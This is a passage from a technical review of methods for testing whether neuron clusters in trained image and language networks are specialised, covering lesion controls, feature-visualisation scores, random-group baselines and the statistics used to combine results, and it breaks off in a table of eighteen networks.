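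Each of the six cultures has its own language, so a neuron that seems specific to Persian culture might just process Persian. Namazifard and Galke therefore used Wikipedia to identify language neurons separately and excluded them from the culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8b, lesioning these caused about 76.3% as much damage as lesioning all the culture neurons.

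The subtraction only partly separates language from culture. It removes only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy on Wikipedia, so a neuron that just misses this cutoff stays in the culture group even if it is closely tied to one language. Wikipedia also differs in style from proverbs and surveys, so a neuron for informal German could be mistaken for a neuron for German culture. Text about the same culture in several languages would be a more direct test.

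### Choosing and testing neurons on the same data

When researchers choose neurons because they seem to matter for a task, they can't use the same data to show that these neurons matter. Suppose we lesion 100 sets of neurons, and each lesion truly lowers accuracy on faces and objects equally. Because the test images are limited, the measured difference between the two drops will vary by chance, say with a standard deviation of 1 point. Lesioning the set that looks most specific to faces will, on average, appear to lower accuracy on faces 2.5 points more than on objects. On new images, the expected difference is zero. Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping.

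The solution is to test on data that wasn't used to choose the neurons. Namazifard and Galke chose neurons using about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per culture and measured the damage on 100,000 others. But the test text came from the same collection, so neurons that respond to quirks of its format could still look specialized for a culture.

The comparison with random neurons also remains unfair on new data, because the chosen group came from a search of the whole network and the random group did not. With enough neurons to choose from, a search might find some that matter slightly more for one arbitrary half of the object classes than for the other, and the difference might persist on new images. A stronger control would repeat the full search for such arbitrary halves. If the dissociation between faces and objects were much larger than that between the halves, the search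 alone could not explain it. In a related comparison, Dobs and colleagues also tested other visual categories and found varying degrees of separation.

Graph-derived clusters avoid this kind of circularity. The clustering algorithm uses only the network's weights, with no information about which neurons matter for faces, so if its clusters match particular tasks, the match did not come from how the neurons were selected. However, these clusters may not match the way the network actually divides work among its neurons.

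### Double dissociation without separate modules

A double dissociation shows that two lesions have different effects, but it does not imply that the network has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995) demonstrated this with a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, even though neither set was dedicated to one kind of word.

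The network represents concrete words, such as "chair", with more features of meaning than abstract words, such as "truth". Two parts of the network process every word. The first makes an initial guess at the word's meaning, and the second, the clean-up pathway, corrects errors in that guess. The extra features make concrete words easier to correct, so they survive damage to the first part better. But concrete words also come to depend on this correction, so they suffer more when the clean-up pathway is severely damaged.

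Plaut also repeated lesions of the same size at the same place, removing different connections at random each time, and the effects varied considerably. Two lesions can therefore harm different words even when they damage the same part equally. In cluster studies, a convincing dissociation should hold across several trained networks and differ clearly from the effects of lesioning many random groups.

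One reply to Plaut is that the lesions did detect a real division of labor, since the clean-up pathway does a different job from the rest of the network, and that the mistake is to name that job after the words that suffer. Bullinaria and Chater (1995), who trained small networks on two tasks, objected instead that double dissociations in networks without separate parts tend to be artifacts of small size. In a small network, a few units can matter a lot for particular items, whereas a larger network spreads the work more evenly. Chance dissociations are therefore less of a concern in large networks, but naming a part after the items that suffer is still a problem, because even a large network can have two pathways that both process every word.

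Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the same kind of inference on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the microprocessor of an early home computer, treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors, and removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games from starting, which produced near-perfect double dissociations. But these transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

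Suppose one program often has to carry a digit when it adds, and another never does. Removing the carrying circuit breaks only the first program, but the circuit's function is to carry digits, so any other program that needs to carry would also fail.

There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to neuron clusters. A single transistor is a tiny part of any circuit, while a cluster may contain a whole mechanism. Three games are a very small set of behaviors, and the pattern of failures across hundreds of programs, chosen to differ in whether they add, carry or compare, would match the true functions much more closely. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that, for both brains and artificial networks, experiments on physical parts need to be combined with a careful breakdown of the behavior and the algorithm behind it.

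*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) grouped neurons in recurrent networks by their activity, as Yang and colleagues had done, and then examined separate periods within each task. Lesioning one cluster harmed only the tasks that required a delayed response. In two memory tasks, the lesion changed the states toward which the network's activity settled during the response, but not while the stimulus was present. This links the cluster to a step that both tasks share, which is a more specific function than "memory tasks". If the cluster has this function, lesioning it should also harm any other task with a delayed response, which new experiments can test.

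## Testing whether a cluster's neurons respond to the same features

Lesioning a set of neurons shows which classes or tasks the network performs worse on without them, but not which input features those neurons responded to. Feature-coherence tests examine the responses directly. Hod and colleagues use feature visualization, which builds an image to excite chosen neurons. Researchers had mostly applied it to single neurons, and Hod and colleagues extended it to whole subclusters.

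### Building an image for a set of neurons

Feature visualization uses gradient ascent. It resembles training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise. At each step, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's response, then adjusts all the pixels to increase that response.

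Without further constraints, the resulting image is usually full of fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron but don't occur in real photographs. A common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes remain.

For a set of neurons, the program needs one quantity that combines all their responses. Hod and colleagues use the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values. They apply it to pre-activation values, the weighted sums that the neurons compute before ReLU turns negative values into zero:

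visualization score of c = highest value found for |a₁(x)| + |a₂(x)| + … + |aₙ(x)|

Here x is the image and a₁ to aₙ are the pre-activation values of the n neurons in the set c. In a convolutional network, a neuron has a value at every position in the image, so Hod and colleagues first sum its absolute values over all positions. They run 100 steps of gradient ascent for each set. They reason that if a single image can strongly excite a whole subcluster, the subcluster's neurons probably help detect related features.

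The same image provides a second measure. Hod and colleagues feed it to the network and calculate the entropy of the class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the network gives one class a probability of 1, and about 2.30 if it gives all ten the same probability. Low entropy counts as a sign that the neurons are coherent with respect to class.

### A two-neuron example

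Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a value from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Neuron A adds the first two pixels, so its value, x₁ + x₂, can reach 2 or −2. The table pairs A with four partners, each of which can also reach 2 or −2 on its own. For each pair, it gives the highest joint score under the L1 norm and, for comparison, the highest plain sum of the two values.

| Partner of neuron A | Relationship to A | Highest L1 score | Highest plain sum |
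|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Same preference | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | Conflicting preference | 2 | 2 |
| −x₁ − x₂ | Opposite sign | 4 | 0 |
| x₃ + x₄ | Different part of the image | 4 | 4 |

When both neurons have the same preference, an all-white image excites both fully. Suppose instead that the partner computes x₁ − x₂, and gradient ascent starts with x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1. Brightening the first pixel raises both neurons' values, but brightening the second raises A's value by as much as it lowers the partner's. Gradient ascent therefore changes only the first pixel, and the joint score stops at 2, half the matching pair's score.

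A neuron with the opposite sign does not conflict with A under the L1 norm. A white image gives A a value of 2 and its partner −2, and both count fully, even though the partner outputs zero after ReLU. Counting the partner can still be justified, because a strongly negative value may carry information about whether a feature is present. Hod and colleagues expect this, which is why they also build their correlation graph from pre-activation values. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead maximizes the plain sum of a group's activations, which would give the opposite pair a score of zero if applied to pre-activation values.

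The two neurons in the last row have no input in common, yet they score as high as the matching pair because one image can activate both. Something similar is possible in real networks. *Feature Visualization*, an online post from Google Research, shows images that blend the features that activate two neurons, one that seems to detect artistic patterns and another that seems to detect lizard eyes. The visualization score therefore measures whether the features that activate the neurons are compatible, which is a weaker property than whether they are the same.

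### Contrast and large activations

The L1 norm is large for any strong response, positive or negative. In the four-pixel example, the score is highest when pixels are fully black or white. In a real network, a high-contrast image may push many neurons in a layer far from zero, which raises the score. This also raises the scores of random groups from the same layer, so comparing a subcluster with them removes part of this effect.

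The comparison fails if the subcluster contains neurons with larger values. If we multiply the weights of the conflicting pair by 5, their joint score rises from 2 to 10, well above the matching pair's 4, although the two neurons conflict as much as before. Filan's rescaling of ReLU neurons can therefore change the visualization score even though it leaves the network's output unchanged.

One correction is to divide each neuron's value by the highest absolute value it can reach on its own, and then add up the results. The matching pair would score 2 and the conflicting pair 1, regardless of scale. Finding these maximums requires a separate optimization for every neuron.

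Two recent methods reduce the effect of contrast in other ways. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* holds the strength of coarse and fine patterns in the image constant and optimizes only their arrangement, so the program can't raise the score by increasing the contrast. *Probing the Probes* (2025) builds images for concept directions, which are patterns of activity across a layer that stand for a concept such as "boat". It divides the match between the layer's activity and the concept direction by the overall size of that activity:

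match = f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the layer's activity and v is the concept direction. Doubling the whole layer's activity doesn't improve the match. For a set of neurons, v could have equal positive entries for the members and zeros elsewhere, although a member with large activations would still count for more. Optimizing this ratio alone often produced fine, noisy patterns, so the method also needs random transformations of the image.

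### What output entropy can miss

Low entropy is evidence only of coherence related to classes. In the ideal digit-adding network, the set of neurons that responds to the left digit is perfectly coherent. But an image built for that set might show a 3 on the left and nothing recognizable on the right, which would leave all ten answers equally likely and the entropy at its maximum of 2.30. Many subclusters might fail the entropy test for the same reason, and Hod and colleagues did find much less coherence with output entropy than with the visualization score.

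Low entropy can also arise without coherence, because a network can be confident about a strange image for reasons unrelated to the chosen neurons. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) suggests that the class output is unreliable on optimized images. They tested images that a standard method had built to excite the output neuron for one class. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of these images to the intended class, and the best of the five networks tested assigned 60.1%. They attribute the errors to irrelevant features in the images. Hod and colleagues optimized pixels directly, whereas the standard method adjusts patterns of different sizes, so the exact rates may not carry over. But if networks often misclassify images built for a class, their output for an image built for a hidden subcluster is weak evidence of what the subcluster does.

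### Correlation pictures and sign alignment

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden neuron by its correlations with every input and output value across a dataset, rather than using optimized images. The input correlations form a picture with one value per pixel. A positive value means the neuron tends to be more active when that pixel has a higher value.

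Averaging these pictures over a cluster can hide what its neurons have in common. If one neuron has a correlation of 0.7 with a pixel and another has −0.7, the average is zero, although both depend strongly on that pixel. Watanabe regards two neurons as having the same role if their correlations are identical or exact opposites, and therefore aligns the signs before averaging:

1. Choose a neuron and calculate the cosine similarity between its correlations and those of every other neuron. This is 1 for the same pattern, −1 for the opposite pattern and 0 for unrelated ones.
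2. Add up these similarities. If the total is negative, reverse the sign of all the neuron's correlations.
3. Repeat with other neurons.

Each reversal raises the neurons' total similarity. If a neuron's similarities to the others add up to −0.8, reversing its sign changes that sum to 0.8 and leaves the similarities between the other neurons unchanged. The procedure stops when no single reversal helps, so it can miss a better arrangement that requires reversing several neurons together.

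Treating opposite neurons as equivalent suits Watanabe's networks, which use sigmoid neurons. Flipping the signs of a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights and bias changes its output from s to 1 − s, and adjustments in the next layer can compensate exactly. ReLU neurons lack this symmetry because they set negative values to zero. In a ReLU network, a neuron that responds to a stroke and one that responds to its absence may therefore have different functions, even though alignment makes them look the same.

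Alignment also makes unrelated neurons look slightly alike, because it turns a chance similarity of −0.1 between two neurons into 0.1. Random groups need to be aligned too for a fair comparison. The pictures work best for neurons that respond to fixed places in the image. A neuron that detects a small loop anywhere in the image might have almost no correlation with any single pixel.

### Two digits side by side

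Hod and colleagues used this method on networks trained on the digit-adding task. They took pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and squeezed each to half its width. Filan and colleagues, who designed the task, had trained networks to about 92% accuracy on it.

The researchers clustered the neurons in four ways, using either weights or activations and either the whole network or one layer at a time. For each first-layer neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its pre-activation value and each pixel, which gave an image of correlations. After 20 rounds of sign alignment, they averaged these images within each cluster. In almost all the clusters, the average correlations were stronger in one half of the image. This pattern was less clear in random groups of the same size.

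This is the most intuitive demonstration of coherence in the image-classifier work, because the reader can see which digit a cluster depends on. But Hod and colleagues compared the clusters with random groups only by eye. They could have calculated the share of each picture's total absolute correlation that falls in the left half. A value near 0.5 would indicate no preference for either half, and a value near 0 or 1 would indicate a strong one. They could then have tested the clusters' values against those of random groups.

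The way the clusters were formed also favors this result. In these fully connected networks, the weight graph includes the pixels, so first-layer neurons with strong weights to the same pixels are likely to end up in the same cluster. Clustering the activation graph groups neurons with correlated activity, and such neurons tend to have similar correlations with the pixels. The pictures therefore partly reflect information the clustering algorithm used. Averaging could also exaggerate the preference. If several neurons share a pattern on the left but depend on different pixels on the right, the right side may fade in the average even though every neuron uses it. Pictures of the individual neurons would reveal this.

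Even if the first layer separated the two digits completely, later layers would have to combine them to add them. Hod and colleagues describe one way to do this once earlier layers have recognized the digits. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons has one neuron for each possible pair. Each neuron receives a signal of 1 from each of its two digits and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The ten pairs that lead to the same answer connect to the same output. Each neuron in this layer responds to a specific pair of digits but depends equally on both halves of the image, so a test that looked only for a preference between left and right would miss its specialization.

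### Optimized images and natural images

The visualization score depends on an image that the network would never normally receive. If the network processes that image differently from photographs, neurons that respond together to it may not do so in ordinary use.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier. They examined last-layer neurons because each one corresponds to a known class. If an image optimized to activate the "cat" neuron represents what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of these activations with rank correlations, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

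The similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations show patterns unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues support these results with a mathematical argument. Suppose we know which images produce a neuron's highest and lowest responses, and the responses themselves, and want to predict its response to a new image. If responses range from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. They prove that no other method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another neuron could have the same extremes but very different responses in between. This is a worst-case result, so neurons in trained networks may be more predictable. But it applies directly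 to the visualization score, which is an estimate of a maximum.

*Feature Visualization* gives an argument for using optimized images. The photographs that most activate a neuron may share many features unrelated to its response, such as grass behind animals. Gradient ascent adds only what raises the response, so it can separate causes from correlates. Geirhos and colleagues agree that visualizations are useful for exploration, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend combining them with real images. Using visualization scores to screen subclusters for further study fits this advice, but treating a high score as evidence of specialization is closer to confirmation, and the evidence for that use is weaker.

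A strong response is also weak evidence that an image resembles a natural one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized an image to excite the face-selective area in a model that predicts human brain responses. The predicted response to this image was about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face. The paper cautions that the model need not treat the image as a face in any everyday sense.

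Görgün and colleagues address the problem by adjusting an image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those from real reference images, rather than by maximizing the response. The references are photographs of the class for class neurons and the image patches that excite the neuron most for hidden neurons. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting class images to the intended class, although the references had supplied information about that class.

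This method can produce a clearer picture of what a group detects, but it doesn't replace the visualization score, because a researcher must first choose reference images for the group, and that choice assumes the neurons have something in common. A more direct check is whether neurons with a high joint score also respond together to new photographs. This would be a useful test for clusters based on weights, but it would largely repeat the clustering criterion for clusters based on activations.

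### Shared examples, labels and descriptions

Natural images can also serve as the main test of coherence. The simplest version collects the images that excite each neuron most and checks whether these images are similar across the neurons in a set. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the 50 image patches that produce the strongest response in each neuron. It compares the activity that the patches produce in the network rather than requiring two neurons to share exactly the same patches, since two ear detectors might respond most strongly to different pictures of ears.

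Cao and colleagues also allow for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Before comparing neurons, Cao and colleagues sort each neuron's patches into groups of similar content. They put two neurons in the same set if any of their patch groups match, so a neuron can belong to more than one set. The image-classifier studies instead assign each neuron to exactly one cluster, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would make either a cat cluster or a car cluster look less coherent.

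To measure whether a group of neurons responds jointly to an image, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its highest activation in the dataset and take the geometric mean. One inactive neuron is enough to make this score low. For three neurons at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 of their maximum, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary average is 0.60. The score avoids two weaknesses of the visualization score by using natural images and not favoring neurons with large activations.

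In ResNet50, Cao and colleagues found groups of neurons that seemed to detect pink petals and green backgrounds and that contributed to the answer "bee". Disabling these groups changed the network's answer on images it had wrongly labeled "bee", while disabling random neurons had a negligible effect. The images whose "bee" score fell most contained the matching features. This is better evidence of coherence than the comparison with random neurons, because Cao and colleagues had already selected neurons with a strong influence on the class. They also formed the groups from shared patches, so shared patches can't serve as an independent test of these groups, though they could for clusters formed from the network's weights.

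Neurons may share favorite images for an incidental reason. Görgün and colleagues show a case where a neuron that detects an animal's ear and another that responds to the background are active on the same picture. Research on language models faces the same problem, because tasks of one kind often use similar wording. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tasks from the same cognitive domain engage overlapping neurons. The effect of domain remained after accounting for each of four measures of similarity between the prompts, which ranged from simple word representations to representations of whole sentences. A similar control for images would check whether neurons still share favorites after accounting for the similarity of the backgrounds.

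Matching neurons against labeled concepts makes the result easier to interpret. In network dissection (Bau et al., 2017), researchers compare the places where a neuron is active with regions that people have labeled, such as "wheel" or "grass". A set's coherence could then be the share of its neurons with the same best-matching label. Hod and colleagues mention network dissection as an option but did not test it. The method can find only labeled concepts. Cao and colleagues point out that descriptions drawn from ImageNet's class labels do not cover low-level features, so a coherent set of edge detectors could go unrecognized.

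Automated descriptions remove the need for a fixed list. Cao and colleagues gave a group's patches to GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and text, and asked it to describe their common features. They report that it did so correctly for groups involved in recognizing great white sharks, but this example only illustrates the method and doesn't measure its accuracy. A model asked for a common feature may find one in almost any collection of images. A stricter test would also have the model describe random groups, then measure how well each description predicts the neurons' responses to new images.

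Researchers can also use lesions to find examples. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) collected 20,339 prompts on which one group of neurons was necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction, and 99.7% of these prompts ended in the article "an". A property shared by such prompts is stronger evidence than one shared by inputs that merely excite the neurons, because it also shows where the model uses the neurons.

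## Comparing clusters with random groups of neurons

Researchers run the same test on a subcluster and on random groups with the same number of neurons, drawn from the same layer. Suppose that removing a subcluster of 16 neurons lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. Removing any 16 neurons from that layer might lower accuracy just as much, so the drop alone doesn't show that the clustering algorithm found anything.

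The random groups must be the same size as the clusters they are compared with, because larger lesions usually do more damage. The visualization score also grows with size because it is a sum of absolute values, so adding a neuron to a set can never lower the highest possible score.

The random neurons have to come from the same layer as the cluster because damage to some layers harms a model much more than damage to others. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports an extreme case from experiments that removed whole layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Five control trials each removed six random layers. In the one trial that removed the first layer, the model's perplexity reached 204,370, while the other trials averaged about 350.

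Even a well-matched random group can be a weak control if the subcluster contains a large share of its layer's neurons. If researchers draw random groups of the same size as the subcluster from a whole layer of 256 neurons, a group shares one neuron on average with a subcluster of 16, but 64 with a subcluster of 128. In the larger case, about half of each control group consists of the subcluster's own neurons, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

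### Neurons with large activations or strong connections

Even with size and layer matched, a subcluster may do more damage than random groups just because its neurons have unusually large activations.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found signs of this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 16 elements of the Python programming language, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and set their outputs to zero. Wilam made the selection in two ways. The first compared each neuron's response with its usual variation at similar positions in the code. The second used one standard for all positions, which let in neurons whose responses were large only because of where they were active. At the end of the main training phase, zeroing the median set from the position-specific selection raised the loss by 0.40 more than zeroing random sets of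 the same size. The figure was 0.73 with the single standard. Wilam's explanation is that zeroing neurons with larger outputs tends to raise the loss more.

A control matched for activation would separate the two effects. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one for features that a second model has learned to find in a language model's activity. Its program adds random features to the control set until removing them would reduce activity about as much as removing the features under study, so the two sets may differ in size. For neurons, one could match both number and activation by sorting a layer's neurons into five bands by average activation and drawing as many from each band as the subcluster has in that band.

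Connection strength needs a similar control. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) examined "keystone" neurons, whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights lowered performance but did not cause a complete collapse. Large weights therefore explained at most part of the damage.

This control is especially important for clusters based on weights. Suppose the algorithm only sorted a layer's neurons into strong and weak ones. Removing a subcluster of strong neurons would do more damage than removing almost any random group, and removing a subcluster of weak neurons would do less, because random groups mix the two kinds. Many subclusters would then rank at the top or the bottom although none had its own function. Hod and colleagues match only for size and layer, so their controls can't rule this out. A related control in *Large-scale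 Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* shuffles neurons between groups while preserving how often each neuron appears.

Matching the random groups to the clusters more strictly on connection strength can also hide a real effect. If neurons develop strong connections because they specialize, comparing them only with neurons whose connections are equally strong removes part of the difference that the test should detect. Reporting results under both stricter and looser matching would show how much they depend on connection strength.

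### From 19 random groups to a result for the network

Hod and colleagues combine the comparisons for a whole network in four steps:

1. Run the test on each subcluster and on 19 random groups matched to it.
2. Count the random groups that outrank the subcluster, b, and calculate the centered percentile, p = (b + 0.5)/20. This is 0.025 if the subcluster outranks all 19 groups and 0.975 if it ranks below all of them.
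3. Average the negative logarithms of the percentiles over the network's n subclusters. The result is the Fisher statistic, −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.
4. Multiply the Fisher statistic by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This gives the network's p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this high if the subclusters were no different from random groups.

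If the subclusters were no different, all 20 possible percentiles would be equally likely and the Fisher statistic would average 0.98.

A network can pass this test even if half of its subclusters rank below all their random groups. Suppose five of a network's ten subclusters rank above all their random groups and the other five rank below all of theirs. Each top-ranked subcluster contributes 3.69 to the sum and each bottom-ranked one contributes 0.03, so the Fisher statistic is about 1.86. Multiplying by 20 gives 37.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

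This result comes from the logarithm. A subcluster at the top adds about 2.7 more to the sum than the chance average of 0.98, while one at the bottom adds only about 1 less. The test is therefore good at detecting a few outstanding subclusters, even among many poor ones. An algorithm that sorted strong neurons from weak ones would also produce such a mix.

Hod and colleagues describe the test as conservative, meaning that it should give fewer false positives than its p-values imply. Their centered percentiles are mid-p-values. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove that Fisher's method is conservative for these if the tests are independent, follow the same distribution and are numerous enough. Their weaker guarantee for smaller numbers of tests puts the p-value in the example at no more than about 0.09. That bound applies to every kind of discrete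 test, so it is probably higher than necessary here. Simulating many sets of ten percentiles from the 20 possible values would give a more exact p-value.

### Combining networks and correcting for many tests

For all but the ImageNet networks, Hod and colleagues train five networks with the same settings and average their p-values. If there is no effect, this average follows the Bates distribution, from which they calculate a combined p-value. When the average a is at most 0.2, the combined p-value is (5a)⁵/120. Five networks with p-values of 0.2 therefore give 1/120, or about 0.008, although none would be significant alone.

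Hod and colleagues chose to average the p-values because an average is less sensitive to a single low value. Suppose one network has a p-value of one in a million and the other four have p-values of 0.5. The combined p-value based on the average is about 0.22, whereas Fisher's method would give about 0.0003.

They repeat this for many combinations of network type, clustering method and measure, so chance could produce some low p-values. To correct for this, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × j/m, where j is its position in the list. That result and all those before it pass. For example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.2, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four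 pass. In the experiments, the cutoff was 0.025.

Hod and colleagues note that the procedure relies on the experiments being independent. But their experiments are not fully independent, because they clustered the same networks in four ways and applied several measures to them. This dependence matters mainly for results near the cutoff.

### The effect measure

The Fisher statistic depends only on ranks, so it doesn't show how much more damage a subcluster does than its random groups. For this, Hod and colleagues calculate an effect measure:

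effect measure = average over subclusters of 2x/(x + μ)

Here x is the subcluster's score and μ is the average score of its random groups. The result is 0 if x is zero, 1 if x equals μ, and close to 2 if x is much larger than μ. A simple ratio, x/μ, would be undefined whenever the random groups did no damage on average. Near 1, the result differs from 1 by about half the relative difference between x and μ, so a value of 1.05 means the subcluster scored about 10% higher than the random average. If a lesion improves accuracy, making x negative, Hod and colleagues replace x with zero.

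The table compares the network from the example with another imaginary one, also with ten subclusters.

| Subclusters | Fisher statistic | p-value | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outrank all 19 random groups and do twice their average damage; five rank below all 19 and do no damage | 1.86 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| All ten outrank 15 of 19 random groups and do 20% more than their average damage | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.09 |

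In the first network, each of the five top-ranked subclusters contributes 4/3 to the effect measure and the others contribute zero, which gives an average of 0.67. So the network passes the Fisher test, but its effect measure is well below 1. Hod and colleagues also found disagreements between the two measures in real networks. They consider this a positive result, because the clustering has found some specialized subclusters even if the typical one is unremarkable.

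Conversely, the Fisher test can miss a modest advantage that every subcluster shares. Ten independent random groups would all rank as high as the second network's subclusters only about once in a million tries, yet the network narrowly fails the usual 0.05 threshold.

The formula also averages below 1 for random groups whenever the groups' scores vary, which Hod and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose half of all groups in a layer do no damage and half do twice the average damage. A randomly chosen group then contributes either 0 or 4/3, so the expected effect measure is 0.67, the same as in the first network. An effect measure below 1 is therefore weak evidence that subclusters matter less than random groups. A fairer baseline would be the effect measure of the random groups, calculated by treating each in turn as the subcluster.

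One very damaging random group can lower the effect measure further. Suppose 18 random groups each lower accuracy by 1 point and a 19th lowers it by 40, so the average drop is about 3.1 points. A subcluster that lowers accuracy by 2 points outranks 18 of the 19 groups, but its effect measure is only about 0.79. Hod and colleagues attribute disagreements between the two summaries to a mixture of high-ranking and low-ranking subclusters, but one extreme random group can also cause them, as in this example.

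### Subclusters of the same network are not independent

The chi-squared test assumes that a network's percentiles are independent. This assumption is doubtful, and Hod and colleagues do not examine it. Subclusters in neighboring layers may belong to the same cluster and process the same signals, so lesioning them may do similar damage. Their percentiles would then provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the Fisher statistic of 1.86 came from five independent results instead of ten, the p-value would be about 0.05 instead of 0.01.

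Subclusters in the same layer affect one another's ranks in a different way. Each neuron belongs to only one subcluster, so if one subcluster contains the layer's few crucial neurons, the others can't. But the random groups for those other subclusters can contain them, which lowers the other subclusters in the ranking. It is therefore hard to predict whether dependence makes the p-value for a particular network too low or too high.

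One solution would be to shuffle the neurons within each layer into new groups of the same sizes as the subclusters and recalculate the Fisher statistic for the whole network. Repeating this many times would show how often a random division does as well as the real one. This accounts for subclusters not sharing neurons, but not for similar damage in connected layers.

### What a verdict on a single cluster would need

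A centered percentile of 0.025 is too low to use as a p-value for one subcluster. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that when b of m random results are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 19 random groups, the p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. An ordinary subcluster would outrank all 19 groups one time in 20, so in a network with 60 ordinary subclusters, about three would do so. The procedure can support a claim about a network, but it doesn't establish which of its subclusters are special.

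*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* did give a verdict on each subcluster. That paper called a subcluster important if it met three conditions:

- Lesioning it did more damage than lesioning any of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
- Accuracy fell by more than 1 percentage point.
- It contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons.

With 100 random groups, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101. The paper applied these criteria to a network with four hidden layers and ten clusters, which gives at most 40 subclusters. If none of them were special, about 0.4 would still meet the first condition by chance on average. The other two conditions exclude effects and groups too small to matter in practice.

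Testing many subclusters requires many more random groups. Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, compares the lowest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then raises the limit for each successive p-value. With 100 subclusters, the lowest p-value has to be 0.0005 or less, which takes at least 1,999 random groups per subcluster. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can require far fewer if many subclusters have low p-values. If 50 of the 100 outranked all their random groups, 39 groups each would be enough, although some of the 50 might be false positives.

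Wilam's main claim is about the sets of Python neurons as a whole, but the paper also tests each set individually. At the end of the main training phase, 14 of the 16 sets did more damage than the average random set, which is strong evidence that the sets as a whole do more damage than random ones. The individual tests compared each set with 320 random sets, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/321, just below the 1/320 that Holm's method requires for the smallest of 16 p-values. Only eight sets passed.

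Wilam also found that a few random sets did exceptional damage and the spread of the results kept growing with more random sets. Ranks are therefore more reliable than the number of standard deviations above the average, because one extreme random set can change the standard deviation considerably but moves a subcluster by only one rank.

Testing every subcluster against 19 random groups, then comparing only the top-ranked ones with many more, would take less computation. The correction would still have to count all the subclusters. A subcluster that contains several influential neurons by luck will outrank new random groups too, because its neurons haven't changed.

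To avoid double dipping, researchers should also retest the selected subclusters and their random groups on held-out images. Adding more random groups can't replace this step, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. With 10,000 images, for example, a difference of 0.1 percentage points between a subcluster and a random group is only ten images.

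## How often clusters pass the tests in image classifiers

Researchers first lesioned graph-based clusters in 2020, to find which clusters in small pruned networks matter for performance and how clusters depend on one another. The main evidence on how often clusters pass functional tests comes from Hod and colleagues, who examined 18 trained networks. In almost every case, more subclusters caused exceptional damage when lesioned than chance would explain. But the average subcluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons, and they found little evidence that subclusters serve particular classes.

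### Eighteen networks and four ways to cluster them

| Network | Size | Images | Copies | Clusters | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | MNIST | 5 | 16 | Both kinds |
| Small convolutional | 3 convolutional layers of 64 neurons | MNIST | 5 | 16 | Both kinds |
| VGG-style | 13 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 16 | Both kinds |
| VGG-16 | 13 convolutional layers | ImageNet | 1 | 32 | Both kinds |
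| VGG-19 | 16 convolutional layers | ImageNet | 1 | 32 | Visualization only |
| ResNet18 | 18 layers | ImageNet | 1 | 32 | Lesions only |

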